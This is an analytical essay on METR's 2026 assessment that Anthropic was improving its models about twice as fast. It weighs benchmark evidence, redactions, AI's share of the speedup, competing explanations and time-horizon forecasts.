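Code counts don't measure how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and the use of AI agents. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

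Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR writes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's own judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. The Indian Express reports that he told critics the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

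Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redactions, which an outsider would need to estimate r and s. It also describes METR's possible conflicts of interest. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

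Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI, which METR calls the AECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes uncertainty in each model's score, but not uncertainty from the choice of models or statistical assumptions.

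| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| AECI, under other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| AECI, allowing for a one-time jump with Claude Mythos | 1.4 |

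The 1.7 comes from Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because METR could include three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but that this reading is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included.

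Toby Ord's objection concerns the same jump. He thinks Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time gain, according to Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. Allowing for this reduces the acceleration to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because one model can get an unusually large share of compute even if total compute is growing at its normal rate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* likewise suggests that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger tier of models, and that progress might slow again afterwards. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic let it publish, which may be true but can't be checked by anyone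 outside the two organisations.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would have multiplied that by about 1.7.

The timing suggests that AI played a large role. Progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. A hiring spree or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but would not easily explain why it continued. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now ran far more. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

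In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. *My picture of the present in AI* implies a power rule under which a 12-fold gain in engineering speed would make progress 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but if staff overestimated their gains by a factor of three, progress would be only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

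So far AI has mostly assisted researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Rodriguez cites Anthropic's own figures on this. According to them, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August 2026, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

METR looked for limits on algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and found no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. It also saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, as the model predicts if s is larger than r. However, a few months of faster growth could also come from one good AI model, and Anthropic redacted the data that might show which explanation is right.

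Anthropic had set a threshold for stronger security and monitoring, which it would reach when AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said publicly that it was still below that pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, one indicator in the private version of the risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic has since declared in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold. A company selling shares has a reason to appear fast, but this admission also creates expensive obligations.

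### Other explanations

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already shown to work. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, and so does the best score on Epoch AI's index, which rose about 1.4 times as fast as its trend over the past year. Another possible explanation, from METR, is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so their scores understate their abilities. Since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest score on Epoch AI's index, catching up can't explain much of the company's further progress. If that progress stays twice as fast over the next year, Naam's explanation will look much weaker.

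Naam also relays an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Anthropic could have accelerated its spending on staff, experiments or AI agents. Spending on agents is both an input and a contribution from AI, so the economists and METR may partly be describing the same thing. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

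Revenue creates a second feedback loop, because better models bring in money for more computing. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Growth in the total sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, became a larger share of it. Chip makers had a similar loop between sales and research, which sustained Moore's Law but did not accelerate it.

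OpenAI attributes most of the steep fall in its models' log-perplexity in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to AI automation. It reports, though, that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks AI could conceivably make a sudden run of discoveries in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027.

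The forum user gw argues that ordinary causes can explain OpenAI's jump. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research arriving at once. Once the company had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the ideas it had accumulated and use computing power it already had. If gw is right, the fall should slow when the backlog of ideas runs out. This explanation fits the dates of OpenAI's jump well, but it doesn't easily explain Anthropic's acceleration, which began about five months earlier and is shown mainly by a different measure.

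It is also unclear why the fall in log-perplexity has no matching break in other measures of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much on tasks that require long reasoning.

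### The slowdown that hasn't clearly arrived

At the start of 2026, some forecasters expected progress to slow. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributed much of the recent gain to reinforcement learning and argued that companies could not keep expanding this stage of training so quickly once it used a large share of their computing power. It predicted that the doubling time of METR's horizons, then about 3.5 months, would begin to lengthen in 2026 and return to seven months in 2027. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had similarly argued that reinforcement learning would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year and then stop adding to it.

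Epoch AI has some evidence that the gains depended on the kind of task. Only one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure used WeirdML, a benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task.

The time horizons give a mixed answer on the predicted slowdown. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

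| Doubling time over the next year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3.5 months (no slowdown) | 57 hours |
| 5.1 months (implied by METR's result) | 27 hours |
| 7 months (immediate return to the old trend) | 18 hours |

Most of the evidence so far is against a slowdown, although the post gave its prediction until 2027 to come true. On the new tasks alone, METR found a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost exactly the pace that the post expected to end. The ECI also rose faster in 2026 than its earlier trend. The 27-hour result is about what a gradual slowdown would produce, but METR measured the two horizons on different tasks, and the uncertainty in the first horizon alone allows a doubling time from 3.7 to 10 months.

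The argument about reinforcement learning could still be right. The steep fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity suggests that improvements in pretraining may have arrived just as those from reinforcement learning were running out, in which case one S-curve replaced another. Testing this would require separate figures for the two stages, which the companies haven't published.

The same post also described the opposite outcome, in which AI speeds up research enough to bend the trend upwards. Its guess was that this would take models with time horizons of about six months, expected in early 2028, and that they would roughly double the pace of research inside AI companies. METR estimates that Anthropic reached about that pace in October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of 27 hours, less than a working week. Anthropic's unreleased models are better, but probably not by enough to close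 the nearly 40-fold gap. Either AI can speed up research long before it can do months of work alone, or METR overestimates how much of the speedup is due to AI.
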